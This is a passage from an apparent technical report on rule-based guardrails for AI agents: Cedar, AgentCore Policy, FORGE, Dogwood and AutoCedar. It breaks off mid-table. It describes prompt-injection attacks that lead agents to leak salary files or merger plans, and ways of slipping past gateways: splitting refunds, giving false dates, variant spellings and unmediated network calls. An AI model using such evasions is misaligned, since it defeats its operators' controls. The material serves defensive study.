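Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and later added experimental support to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Someone still has to assign the first labels. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its repositories can mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Marking private content as trusted is risky if an employee copies an outsider's bug report into a private repository. In Agent Framework, a tool the developer forgets to label counts as a source of trusted,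 public data. Microsoft is considering the opposite default.

Even correct labels describe only where data came from and who may see it. The consequential-actions policy permits any call in a trusted conversation, so it does not stop an agent that misreads the worker's own request and pays a bill twice. FIDES assumes that the user and the main model are trustworthy and only outside data is hostile. A company that wants to limit how much an agent can pay, regardless of why it pays, needs a rule about the call itself.

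## Cedar: rules about single calls that a solver can analyse

Cedar is a language for writing rules about individual requests, such as a limit on how much an agent may refund. Amazon Web Services (AWS) created it for ordinary applications, where it decides, for example, who may read a shared to-do list. AWS now also uses it to check agents' tool calls. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain that they kept the language simple enough for software to work out exactly what a set of rules permits.

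### How Cedar decides

A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The context holds other facts, such as the time or the arguments of a tool call.

Suppose a shop has a customer-service agent with a refund tool. The shop wants only users with the role `refund-agent` to issue refunds through it, and only for amounts below 200. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a rule with these conditions. In the syntax of AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, slightly shortened, it looks like this:

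```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The part in parentheses says which requests the rule applies to, and the `when` clause adds conditions. A second rule, adapted from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, blocks refunds on orders more than 90 days old:

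```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
    < context.system.now
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does:

| Role | Amount | Age of order | `permit` matches | `forbid` matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | 150 | 10 days | Yes | No | Allow |
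| refund-agent | 200 | 10 days | No | No | Deny |
| support | 50 | 10 days | No | No | Deny |
| refund-agent | 150 | 120 days | Yes | Yes | Deny |

Cedar denies the second and third requests because no rule permits them, which is the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. It denies the fourth because `forbid` always overrides `permit`. A security team can therefore add a `forbid` rule without first reading all of other teams' `permit` rules.

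Cedar applies a rule exactly as written, so small mistakes matter. In an AWS example, refunds should be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule tests for `amount < 500` and would block a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate, for example because the request lacks a fact the rule needs. This is more dangerous for `forbid` rules, since skipping one can let through a request that should be blocked, while skipping a `permit` rule can only block requests. If the agent left out the order date, Cedar would skip the 90-day rule and allow a refund of 150 on an order of any age. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance. It checks the rules against a schema that describes the tools and their arguments, and rejects any rule that reads an optional argument without first checking that it is present. Whoever writes the rule still has to decide what should happen when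 the date is missing.

The reliability of a rule also depends on who supplies each fact. The role comes from the user's login token, which the language model cannot change. The amount comes from the model, but this is safe because the tool pays the same amount that Cedar checked. In this example the order date also comes from the model, so the model can get past the 90-day rule by giving a false date. To enforce that rule reliably, the shop would have to take the date from its own order records.

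### Proofs about the language

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. They proved these properties of the model:

- **Default deny and explicit allow:** Cedar denies a request if no `permit` rule matches, so every request it allows has a matching `permit` rule.
- **Forbid overrides permit:** Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` rule matches.
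- **Order independence:** neither the order of the rules nor duplicate rules can change a decision.
- **Sound slicing:** to save time, Cedar evaluates only the rules that could apply to a request, and its decision is the same as if it had evaluated all of them.
- **Validation soundness:** a rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user.
- **Termination:** Cedar always reaches a decision.

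The Lean model has 1,673 lines. The code that AWS runs is written in Rust and is about nine times as long. AWS has not proved that the Rust code matches the model. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that tools for proving Rust programs correct could not yet handle code of this kind, and that production software written in Lean would be hard to maintain. Instead, they test the two versions daily with a program that generates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement.

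The researchers found four bugs while working on the proofs, including one that could make the validator run forever. Random testing found 21 more, including a case where the two versions gave different results on whether an IP address could contain octal numbers. But testing missed at least nine bugs. One was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, and no random input triggered it. Cedar's assurance is therefore weaker than seL4's, whose proof covers the kernel's actual C code. A company that uses Cedar has to include the Rust code in its trusted computing base.

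Lean's *Test "cedar"* reports that several separately written proof checkers accept the Cedar proofs, so a bug in Lean's own checker is unlikely to be a problem.

### What a particular policy permits

The Lean theorems hold for every Cedar policy, including one that permits all refunds. To find out what a particular policy permits, Cedar's analysis tool translates it into a logical formula for an SMT solver. The solver either finds a request that makes the formula true or proves that none exists.

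Suppose the shop decides that its agent must not refund gift cards, and adds an exception to the end of the `permit` rule:

```
unless { context.input.category == "gift_card" };
```

Later, an employee edits the exception:

```
unless { context.input.category == "gift_card" &&
         context.input.amount > 100 };
```

The new version has an extra condition and may look stricter. To compare the two, let *R* mean that the user has the right role, *g* that the item is a gift card, and *a* the amount. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the two rules are:

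- old = *R* ∧ (*a* < 200) ∧ ¬*g*
- new = *R* ∧ (*a* < 200) ∧ ¬(*g* ∧ *a* > 100)

The tool uses the solver to look for a request that the new rule permits and the old one does not (new ∧ ¬old). This simplifies to *R* ∧ *g* ∧ (*a* ≤ 100), so the solver might return a refund of 50 on a gift card. The tool then checks for the reverse, old ∧ ¬new. Such a request would have to be both for a gift card and not for one, so the solver finds none. The edit therefore widened access without removing any, because the employee had narrowed the exception instead of the permission. AWS gives a similar example, where an edit to a discount rule lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items.

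When the solver finds no such request, the result covers every possible amount and user. The same method can detect a rule that never matches, such as one requiring a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. It can also detect a `permit` rule that a `forbid` rule always overrides.

The solver checks only the properties it is given. Cedar's integers can be negative, so the condition `amount < 200` also permits a refund of −50, which some payment systems might treat as a charge to the customer. The old and new rules both permit this, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to check whether the policy permits any amount below zero.

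A mistake in the translation from rules to formulas could make all these answers wrong. Cutler and colleagues had proved the translation correct on paper and were still working on a machine-checked proof. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) completes one in Lean for five analyses that AWS uses. These analyses check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy permits everything another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies both permit any of the same requests. The proofs show that the analyses miss no real counterexamples and report no false ones if the SMT solver is correct. AWS again runs a Rust version and tests it against the Lean one.

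Torlak also tried a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. The solver typically answered a query in under 40 milliseconds, and the tool found likely mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of the eight applications. Even people who know the language well can write rules that don't work together as they expect.

### Why Cedar has no loops

These analyses are possible because Cedar leaves out features that most programming languages have, above all general loops. A rule with a loop might never finish, and no algorithm can always tell whether two policies with unrestricted loops permit the same requests. Cutler and colleagues point out that Rego, a popular and more expressive alternative to Cedar, is based on a kind of language for which this question is undecidable. A Cedar rule can depend on only a limited number of facts, so its formula is finite.

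Cedar's translation has to handle groups carefully to avoid questions the solver may be unable to answer. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but two teams cannot belong to each other. Without this restriction, the solver might return a false counterexample in which teams A and B belong to each other. The translation applies the restriction only to the users, teams and other items that the policy can refer to, which are always finite in number. A general statement that no team belongs to itself would cover every possible team, and the solver might then run out of time or fail to reach an answer. If the solver's answer still contains a circle among other teams, Torlak's software removes the circle before showing the counterexample.

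The question is also easier than the one Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable, because Cedar rules cannot change permissions and the analysis covers only the current policy.

Cedar's simplicity limits what its rules can do. For example, a rule cannot go through the items in an order and add up their prices, so the shop's software would have to calculate the total and include it in the context. The simplicity also helps make decisions fast. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on average, depending on the application.

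### AgentCore Policy

AWS applies Cedar to agents through Policy, a feature of its AgentCore service for building and running agents. AWS released a preview on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and the full version on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate.

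A gateway between the agent and its tools acts as the reference monitor. When the agent calls the refund tool, the gateway builds a Cedar request from the user's login and the call's arguments, and forwards the call only if Cedar allows the request. The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the policy would always deny. When a customer attaches a policy to a gateway, AWS runs the solver's checks and rejects the policy if they find an error.

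AWS calls this arrangement "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent". It acknowledges in the same article that this is true only of calls that go through the gateway, so the shop has to close off other routes to its payment service, such as a shell tool.

Most of the evidence for Cedar and AgentCore comes from AWS. AWS employees wrote most of the research on Cedar, and the company's article on why it chose the language for agents reports neither an attack success rate nor utility. Outside assessments are mostly analysts' comments on Greenlight, a newer AWS service. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight looks for gaps and conflicts in a company's rules, including combinations of permissions that could be dangerous.

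CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes two of these analysts, whose cautions also apply to Cedar. Shashi Bellamkonda notes that the protection also depends on the tools working as described. Frank Dickson points out that a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another. In the shop's policy, a model that writes the category as `giftcard` avoids the exception for `gift_card`. Neither analyst reports a test of how often the rules stop harmful calls or block legitimate ones.

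### Five refunds of 199

The refund rule limits the damage from a single call, whatever the agent's reason for making it. If a hidden instruction in a customer's message leads the agent to request a refund of 5,000, the gateway blocks it. If the request is for 150, the gateway allows it, because the role is right, the amount is acceptable, and the rule doesn't check whether the shop owes the customer money.

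The agent can also make several calls. Five refunds of 199 total 995, nearly five times the limit, but the gateway allows them all because each one satisfies the rule. Even without an attacker, an agent trying to help a customer with a claim for 995 might split the refund after the gateway refuses the full amount. The solver's analysis would not reveal this problem, since it would correctly show only that the policy never permits a refund of 200 or more in one call.

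Standard Cedar policies are stateless, according to AWS's documentation, so each decision depends only on the current request. The shop could work around this by having another program record each refund and add the day's total to the context. A rule could then require `context.refundedToday + context.input.amount < 200`, and the gateway would refuse the second refund of 199. Cedar's proofs would cover the comparison, but not the program that keeps the total. InfoQ (2026) reports that Dogwood, a newer AWS language built on Cedar, fills in such context fields from earlier events.

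## FORGE and Dogwood: rules about sequences of actions

A limit on the total amount an agent can refund depends on its earlier refunds, which Cedar does not record. The research system FORGE and Dogwood, a language that AWS built on Cedar, record an agent's past actions and let rules refer to them.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

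1. The monitor sees a single run, so the policy must judge each run without comparing it with others.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. If a half-finished run is unacceptable as it stands, a later step might put it right, but the program might also stop before that step. The monitor therefore has to reject the run immediately, which rules out every possible continuation too.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run must go wrong at some definite point.

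Together, these conditions mean that for every unacceptable run σ there is a step *i* such that any run with the same first *i* steps as σ is also unacceptable. This is the definition of a safety property. For example, once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver them, because the seller can choose to do nothing.

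Some safety properties are also impossible for a monitor to enforce. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but no monitor can stop time to prevent one. Monitors for agents usually refuse a call and return an error message instead of ending the run. Schneider considered this variation and found that it does not enlarge the set of policies a monitor can enforce.

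A monitor can enforce more rules if it is allowed to change what the program does. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, monitors that can hold back a program's actions and insert others. Suppose the shop wants an entry in its audit log for every refund, and the agent issues the refund first. A monitor that can only stop the agent has to block the refund or allow it without any guarantee that the entry will follow. An edit automaton can report to the agent that the refund went through, hold it back until the agent writes the entry, and then carry out both. Databases treat transactions similarly.

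Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. ("Reasonable" means that a computer can check the property and that doing nothing satisfies it.) But much of an agent's work depends on the real results of its actions, and a monitor can simulate an action only if the agent does not need the real result before the monitor allows or blocks the action. They point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then block the email.

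Neither kind of monitor can enforce information-flow rules exactly, because these rules compare possible runs and a monitor observes only one. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter safety property, which also rules out some harmless runs. A crude example is a rule that forbids all outside email once the agent has opened the payroll folder. TACIT's compiler does not have this limit because it analyses a program's text, and therefore all its possible runs, before the program starts.

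### How FORGE reaches a decision

FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), uses a less crude approximation. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, where an arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Before each action, FORGE turns the graph into a list of facts and applies the operator's rules to them.

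This example, adapted from theirs, follows the agent that reads a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction:

| Event | What happens | Base facts |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | The worker asks for a summary of the document | |
| v2 | The agent requests the document | |
| v3 | The document arrives | `UntrustedInput(v3)` |
| v4 | The agent requests the salary file | |
| v5 | The salaries arrive | `SensitiveInput(v5)` |
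| v6 | The agent requests an email to an outside address | `ExternalSend(v6)`, `DependsOn(v6, v3)`, `DependsOn(v6, v5)` |

The rules are in Datalog, a language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and":

```
1  Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
2  Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
3  HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
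4  HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
5  Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE derives the denial as follows:

- The document is untrusted, so rule 1 gives `Tainted(v3)`.
- The email depends on the document, so rule 2 gives `Tainted(v6)`.
- The salary file is sensitive, so rule 3 gives `HasSecret(v5)`.
- The email depends on the salary file, so rule 4 gives `HasSecret(v6)`.
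- The email is going outside the company and has both labels, so rule 5 gives `Deny(v6)`.

FORGE then blocks the email and sends the agent the reason. Rules can also derive `Allow`, but a denial always takes priority. If the rules derive neither, the operator's default applies.

Rules 2 and 4 refer to themselves, so they can follow a chain of influence of any length, including one that passes through several agents. Cedar has no equivalent. Datalog always finishes evaluating such rules, although they could run forever in an ordinary programming language. Its basic rules cannot create new events, so a graph with a hundred events allows at most a hundred `Tainted` facts, and each round of derivation either adds a fact or is the last. Rules may also use "not", for example to deny a call that has no approval, as long as no fact depends on its own absence. This restriction ensures that the same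 facts always give the same answer.

FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including language models. In one demonstration, a model checks whether a reply about someone's availability reveals private reasons, such as a doctor's appointment. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss a cleverly worded reply. If it does, the Datalog engine would apply its rules correctly to a wrong fact.

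The graph matters most when the order of events is not enough to check a rule. In another demonstration, a coding agent may publish its changes only after security scanners have passed every recent edit. A scan counts for an edit only if the scan depends on that edit, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards.

### Two conditions for the guarantee

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never takes place, given complete mediation and faithful observation. Faithful observation requires the facts to correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities of those involved.

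FORGE meets the first condition by attaching checks to the functions through which agent software calls tools and makes web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses these checks. The second condition can fail if one of these functions starts several tasks at once, because FORGE may then decide before it has recorded all their events.

An unnecessary arrow in the graph is safer than a missing one, since it can only add labels. FORGE treats anything a language model writes as depending on every message in its conversation, so labels spread much as they do in FIDES. If the agent has read both the vendor's document and the salary file, rule 5 blocks even a harmless message telling the vendor that the document arrived.

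### Blocking leaks and unapproved queries

In the simplest test, Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained a fake system update claiming that executives had authorised the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. With only a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them under any of three policy settings, and it completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials of one attack on a small model show that the software works but give little evidence of how often other attacks would succeed.

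The second test used MALADE, a system in which five agents search US drug labels to answer questions such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. An agent needed approval before it could query the label database, and approval did not carry over to a new session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. They also attempted 40 with FORGE, which blocked them all, and the agents then got approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, while the average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds. The test shows that FORGE can enforce an order of steps, but it doesn't show that the approvals were meaningful, because the error message included an instruction to keep asking until approval was given.

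### Customer-service rules

For τ²-bench, the researchers translated the airline's and the shop's English rules into Datalog, with several dozen rules for each. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on all the airline and retail tasks, with four trials per task. The agents had the English rules in their prompts whether or not FORGE was running. The table groups the results by whether FORGE blocked anything in the four trials of a given task and model:

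| Domain | Group | Task-model pairs | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | All | 150 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| | Something blocked | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| | Nothing blocked | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail | All | 342 | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| | Something blocked | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| | Nothing blocked | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The whole improvement comes from tasks where FORGE blocked something. Most of it comes from GPT-5.2 on airline tasks, where its score rose from 63.0% to 77.5% while Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The median check took under a millisecond.

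Many of the blocked calls were cancellations that the airline does not allow. For example, booking by accident is not a sufficient reason to cancel, but a customer may still cancel a business-class ticket or a booking made within the past 24 hours. TACIT's types could not express this rule, but FORGE can check it against the reservation the agent has already retrieved.

Success rates also miss some violations, because τ²-bench mainly scores the final state of the database. In 17 of the 1,368 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before it had verified the customer's identity. Thirteen of those trials still received full marks.

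Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the text of the airline rules into a policy. They tested five translations, each on three tasks with five trials per task. Two translations matched the handwritten policy's perfect score, but the worst completed only 10 of 15 trials. In seven of the eight failures across all five translations, the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main error was requiring an approved reason for every cancellation, when the original text requires one only if the customer relies on travel insurance.

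The researchers had also asked the same underlying model to judge recorded agent runs against the English rules, and its judgements agreed with each translation on every decision. This check cannot detect a misreading that the model makes both when translating and when judging. In the recordings the researchers examined, every attempted cancellation was a violation, so a rule that banned all cancellations would also have passed the check.

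### Security at the expense of utility

On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced both attacks and useful work. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ran all the user tasks and attacks five times. The agent in these results also had a simple built-in defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Added defence | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
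|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with an information-flow rule | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow rule comes from FIDES and blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text. But the test used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without the variables that FIDES uses to keep such text out of the conversation. The 33.2% therefore shows the downside of the rule alone, not how the full FIDES system performs.

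The provenance rules check where each argument came from. The user must have asked for that kind of action, and the destination must come from the user's request or another trusted source. If the worker gives her manager's address, the agent may write to it even after reading the vendor's document. If she asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the listing and blocks the deletion of any other. This is more precise than labelling the whole conversation, which explains why utility is almost twice as high as with the information-flow rule.

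The 0.9% overstates the remaining danger because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks every harmful call. Without these cases, the rate is 0.2%. All the remaining successes came from a travel attack that gets the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply, which involves no tool call for FORGE to check. When the researchers removed the repeated request, three attacks also led the agent to book an expensive hotel. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, and no rule checked her price limit.

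The tool filter, in which a language model chooses which tools to permit based on the user's request, let through 3.1% of attacks but preserved more utility than either FORGE policy. An operator who needs a guarantee can't rely on it, because the model may permit too many tools and an attack may need only the permitted ones.

Rules raised success on τ²-bench because they were part of the definition of a correct answer. A blocked call was usually a mistake, and blocking it kept the database correct and gave the agent another chance. Rules lowered success on AgentDojo, where they treated the origin of data as a sign of an attack. When there is no attacker, most blocks stop a legitimate step, and the agent often has no permitted way to finish. Agents completed 76% of the airline trials in which FORGE blocked something, but only 24% of such runs on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with the provenance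 rules.

### Dogwood and the repeated refund

Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a FORGE rule about the past hour has to compare timestamps explicitly. Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in August 2026, is designed for such rules. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood rules can also include a `when temporal` clause about earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists operators that test whether something happened within a period, test whether a condition has held since some event, count events, and add up amounts.

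The shop can use the last of these to stop an agent that makes five refunds of 199. This rule adapts a spending limit from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum refund for (refund: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
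      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: refund
        } && tp(moment)))) == refunded
    && refunded >= 200
};
```

The part beginning with `formerly within 24h` finds the refund requests from the past day, including the current one. The `sum` expression adds their amounts, and `tp(moment)` keeps two refunds of the same amount separate by tying each to its own point in time. The first refund of 199 gives a total of 199, so the rule does not apply. The second brings the total to 398, so the gateway blocks the request. The shop still needs its `permit` rule, because Dogwood also denies requests by default. The shop should also forbid negative amounts, since a "refund" of −199 would bring the total back to zero.

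The word `request` in the rule matters because Dogwood records a `request` event when the gateway authorises a call, but a `response` event only after the tool has finished. InfoQ describes AWS's example of an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no transfer has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

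Approvals are harder to protect in this way. A shop could allow a refund only if a manager approved the same order and amount within the past hour, but one approval would then cover any number of identical refunds. AWS's solution is to require that no refund has been completed since the latest approval. The rule has to check responses rather than requests, because the current request would otherwise count against itself. Two refunds requested at the same moment could therefore both use one approval.

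### Sessions and maturity

Dogwood's history covers a single session, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's ID. If that software starts a new session for each chat, a customer who opens five chats could still get five refunds of 199. AWS warns that a session limit is "not a security control against a determined caller", who can reset the count by changing the ID. The shop should at least generate the ID in software that the agent cannot influence. It would still need a separate record of refunds to enforce a limit across sessions.

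Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the sessions in progress, and new sessions start with no history. According to AWS, a policy engine can hold 25 temporal policies, each with at most three temporal operators, and no policy can depend on events more than 24 hours old. The gateway and its tools must be in the same AWS account and region.

The biggest drawback is losing Cedar's automated analysis. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar because the analysis tools do not support temporal conditions. The solver could find the employee's mistake in the gift-card exception, but the shop has no equivalent check for the 24-hour refund rule. Checking a request can also take longer as the history grows.

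AgentCore supports temporal policies, but AWS described the Dogwood interpreter it released in August as a tool for exploring and testing the language, not for production use. An operator who runs Dogwood independently also needs an event log with authenticated events and reliable timestamps. AWS has since released the Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood. AWS also plans to support liveness properties, such as a rule that the agent must eventually notify the customer. By Schneider's argument, a gateway that can only refuse calls could not enforce such a rule.

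Dogwood records when events happened and what data they contained, but its rules do not follow a graph of influence as FORGE's do. Dogwood's rules can compare values, for example by allowing a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier. This stops the agent from making a transfer to an account number it invented, but not from looking up the wrong customer.

### Scoring a path by its risk

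FORGE and Dogwood give yes-or-no answers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that a policy should instead return the probability of a violation, based on the agent's identity, the steps taken so far (the path), the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. A central engine would use these probabilities to keep the expected number of violations across all of a company's agents within an acceptable limit.

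Ordinary access control is then a special case that ignores the path, and a FORGE rule can be seen as another that returns only 0 or 1. Prompts make some paths less likely but don't evaluate any of them. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential deal data away from its traders. An advisory agent that has read such data might delegate a task to a trading agent. Each agent may have stayed within its own permissions, so a policy has to consider both agents' paths to detect the violation.

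Probabilities suit uncertain judgements, such as whether a message reveals private information. FORGE has to turn a classifier's score into a yes or no. Palumbo and colleagues suggest a future extension that would carry the uncertainty through to the decision. But a limit on expected violations is weaker than a guarantee. If a company allows calls that each have a 1% risk of a violation, and its agents make 10,000 of them, it should expect about 100 violations.

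The risk scores also have to be accurate. Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework without experiments and leave how to calibrate risk as an open problem. Past runs could show how often a sequence of calls has caused harm, but an attacker can look for a sequence that scores low because nobody has misused it before.

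## AutoCedar: turning written requirements into a checked policy

Most of the rules in the previous sections began as English sentences that somebody had to translate. A solver can prove that a Cedar policy permits nothing beyond a formal limit, but it cannot check whether that limit is what the company meant. Using a language model to translate the rules doesn't solve this, because the model can misread them, as one did with FORGE's airline policy.

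*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a dilemma in using a language model to turn written requirements into a policy. If the requirements are complete and unambiguous, ordinary software can compile them without a model, but if they are ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the model's interpretation against. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a way forward, which is to settle the ambiguities first. A reviewer approves the meaning of the requirements in small pieces, AutoCedar calculates a formal target from those pieces, and a model then writes the policy.

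### Vocabulary first, then one condition per sentence

The paper's example is a web app through which a musician shares her new album. AutoCedar starts with the app's Cedar schema, which declares the kinds of users and resources, their attributes and the possible actions. If the app has no schema yet, a language model proposes one declaration at a time, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, approves or rejects each one.

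The model then proposes a map that classifies each sentence as adding a way to perform an action, restricting every way of performing it, or requiring nothing. The reviewer has to approve this map because a sentence can be ambiguous. The "also" in "The producer may also download any track" probably means that the producer can download without belonging to the band, but it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may download.

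Next, the model writes one Cedar condition for each requirement:

| Requirement | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Band members may download any track | A way to download | `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)` |
| The producer may also download any track | Another way to download | `principal.isProducer` |
| No one may download a track under embargo | Restricts all downloads | `!resource.underEmbargo` |
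| Fans may stream a track once it is released | A way to stream | `principal.isFan && resource.isReleased` |
| The app denies all other requests | Makes both lists complete | None |

Before the reviewer sees a condition, automated checks confirm that it fits the schema, permits some requests but not all of them, and cannot cause an error. The reviewer then compares a plain-English version of the condition with the original sentence. Only the reviewer can catch a condition that passes the automated checks but means something different from the original.

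### Floors and ceilings

From the approved conditions, AutoCedar calculates floors and ceilings for each action. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is the largest set that it may allow. Let *m* mean that the user belongs to the album's band, *p* that the user is a producer, and *e* that the track is under embargo. The limits on downloads are:

- floor for band members = *m* ∧ ¬*e*
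- floor for producers = *p* ∧ ¬*e*
- ceiling = (*m* ∧ ¬*e*) ∨ (*p* ∧ ¬*e*)

If *F* is the set of requests in either floor and *C* is the ceiling, the set *P* of downloads the policy allows must satisfy *F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*. Here *F* and *C* are identical, so the policy must allow exactly these downloads.

This is because the last sentence of the requirements rules out everything they do not describe. Without that sentence, AutoCedar would ask the reviewer whether each list was complete. If the reviewer said no, the ceiling on downloads would be just ¬*e*, and the policy could also let a journalist download any track that was not under embargo. Streaming would have no ceiling, because no sentence restricts it. Actions the requirements never mention have no floor or ceiling either. If the app's schema included deleting tracks, no check would reject a policy that let fans delete them.

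A language model now writes the whole policy from the schema and a plain-English summary of the limits. The solver tests the policy against every floor and ceiling. If a test fails, AutoCedar sends the model a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, but the model cannot change the limits. In the album example, the first policy passed all seven checks, so Vatsa and colleagues deleted its embargo rule to demonstrate a failure. The solver then found that a producer from outside the band could download an embargoed track. A real failure occurred with a conference-management system, where the first policy stopped a reviewer from reading their own submitted review. The second version passed all 79 checks.

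Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that joining the floors produces a policy that passes every check AutoCedar calculates. The model's search is needed only when the target comes from a source other than AutoCedar. When AutoCedar builds its own target, the hard part is done before the model starts writing the policy.

### Two readings of "band member"

The schema could represent band members in a simpler way, by giving each user a role. The condition for downloads would then be:

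```
principal.role == "band member"
```

This lets a member of any band on the app download the album, even though it looks like a faithful translation. The condition in the table avoids the problem by following links from the track to its album, then to the album's band, and then to the band's members.

No later check can catch the mistake, because AutoCedar calculates the floor and the ceiling from the approved condition, so both would include the drummer of an unrelated band. The solver would confirm that the policy lets this drummer download the album and would reject any policy that did not. A schema with only roles also cannot express which band made the album, so the model could not write the correct rule even if it interpreted the requirement correctly.

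The album run probably contains a mistake of this kind. The condition `principal.isProducer` is true of any producer on the app, even one who didn't work on the album. A language model acted as the reviewer in this run and approved the condition, and the final policy passed every check. Vatsa and colleagues use the sentence about producers to show how a person could correct the policy later. Someone has to notice the problem first, but AutoCedar then sends only that sentence back to the model, adds a producer attribute to albums and keeps the other approvals, because it records which conditions came from which sentence.

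### What the tests measured

AutoCedar, run with either GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in CedarBench, a benchmark by the same researchers. The average task took fewer than three attempts and cost less than five cents. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 with one attempt and no feedback, 94 with the verifier's raw feedback, and all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions to tighten or loosen the policy. But CedarBench supplies the schema, floors and ceilings, so these results show only that a model can satisfy a target someone else defined.

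Two other tests started from English requirements and compared AutoCedar with direct generation, in which the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy without a target:

| Test | Result | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|---|
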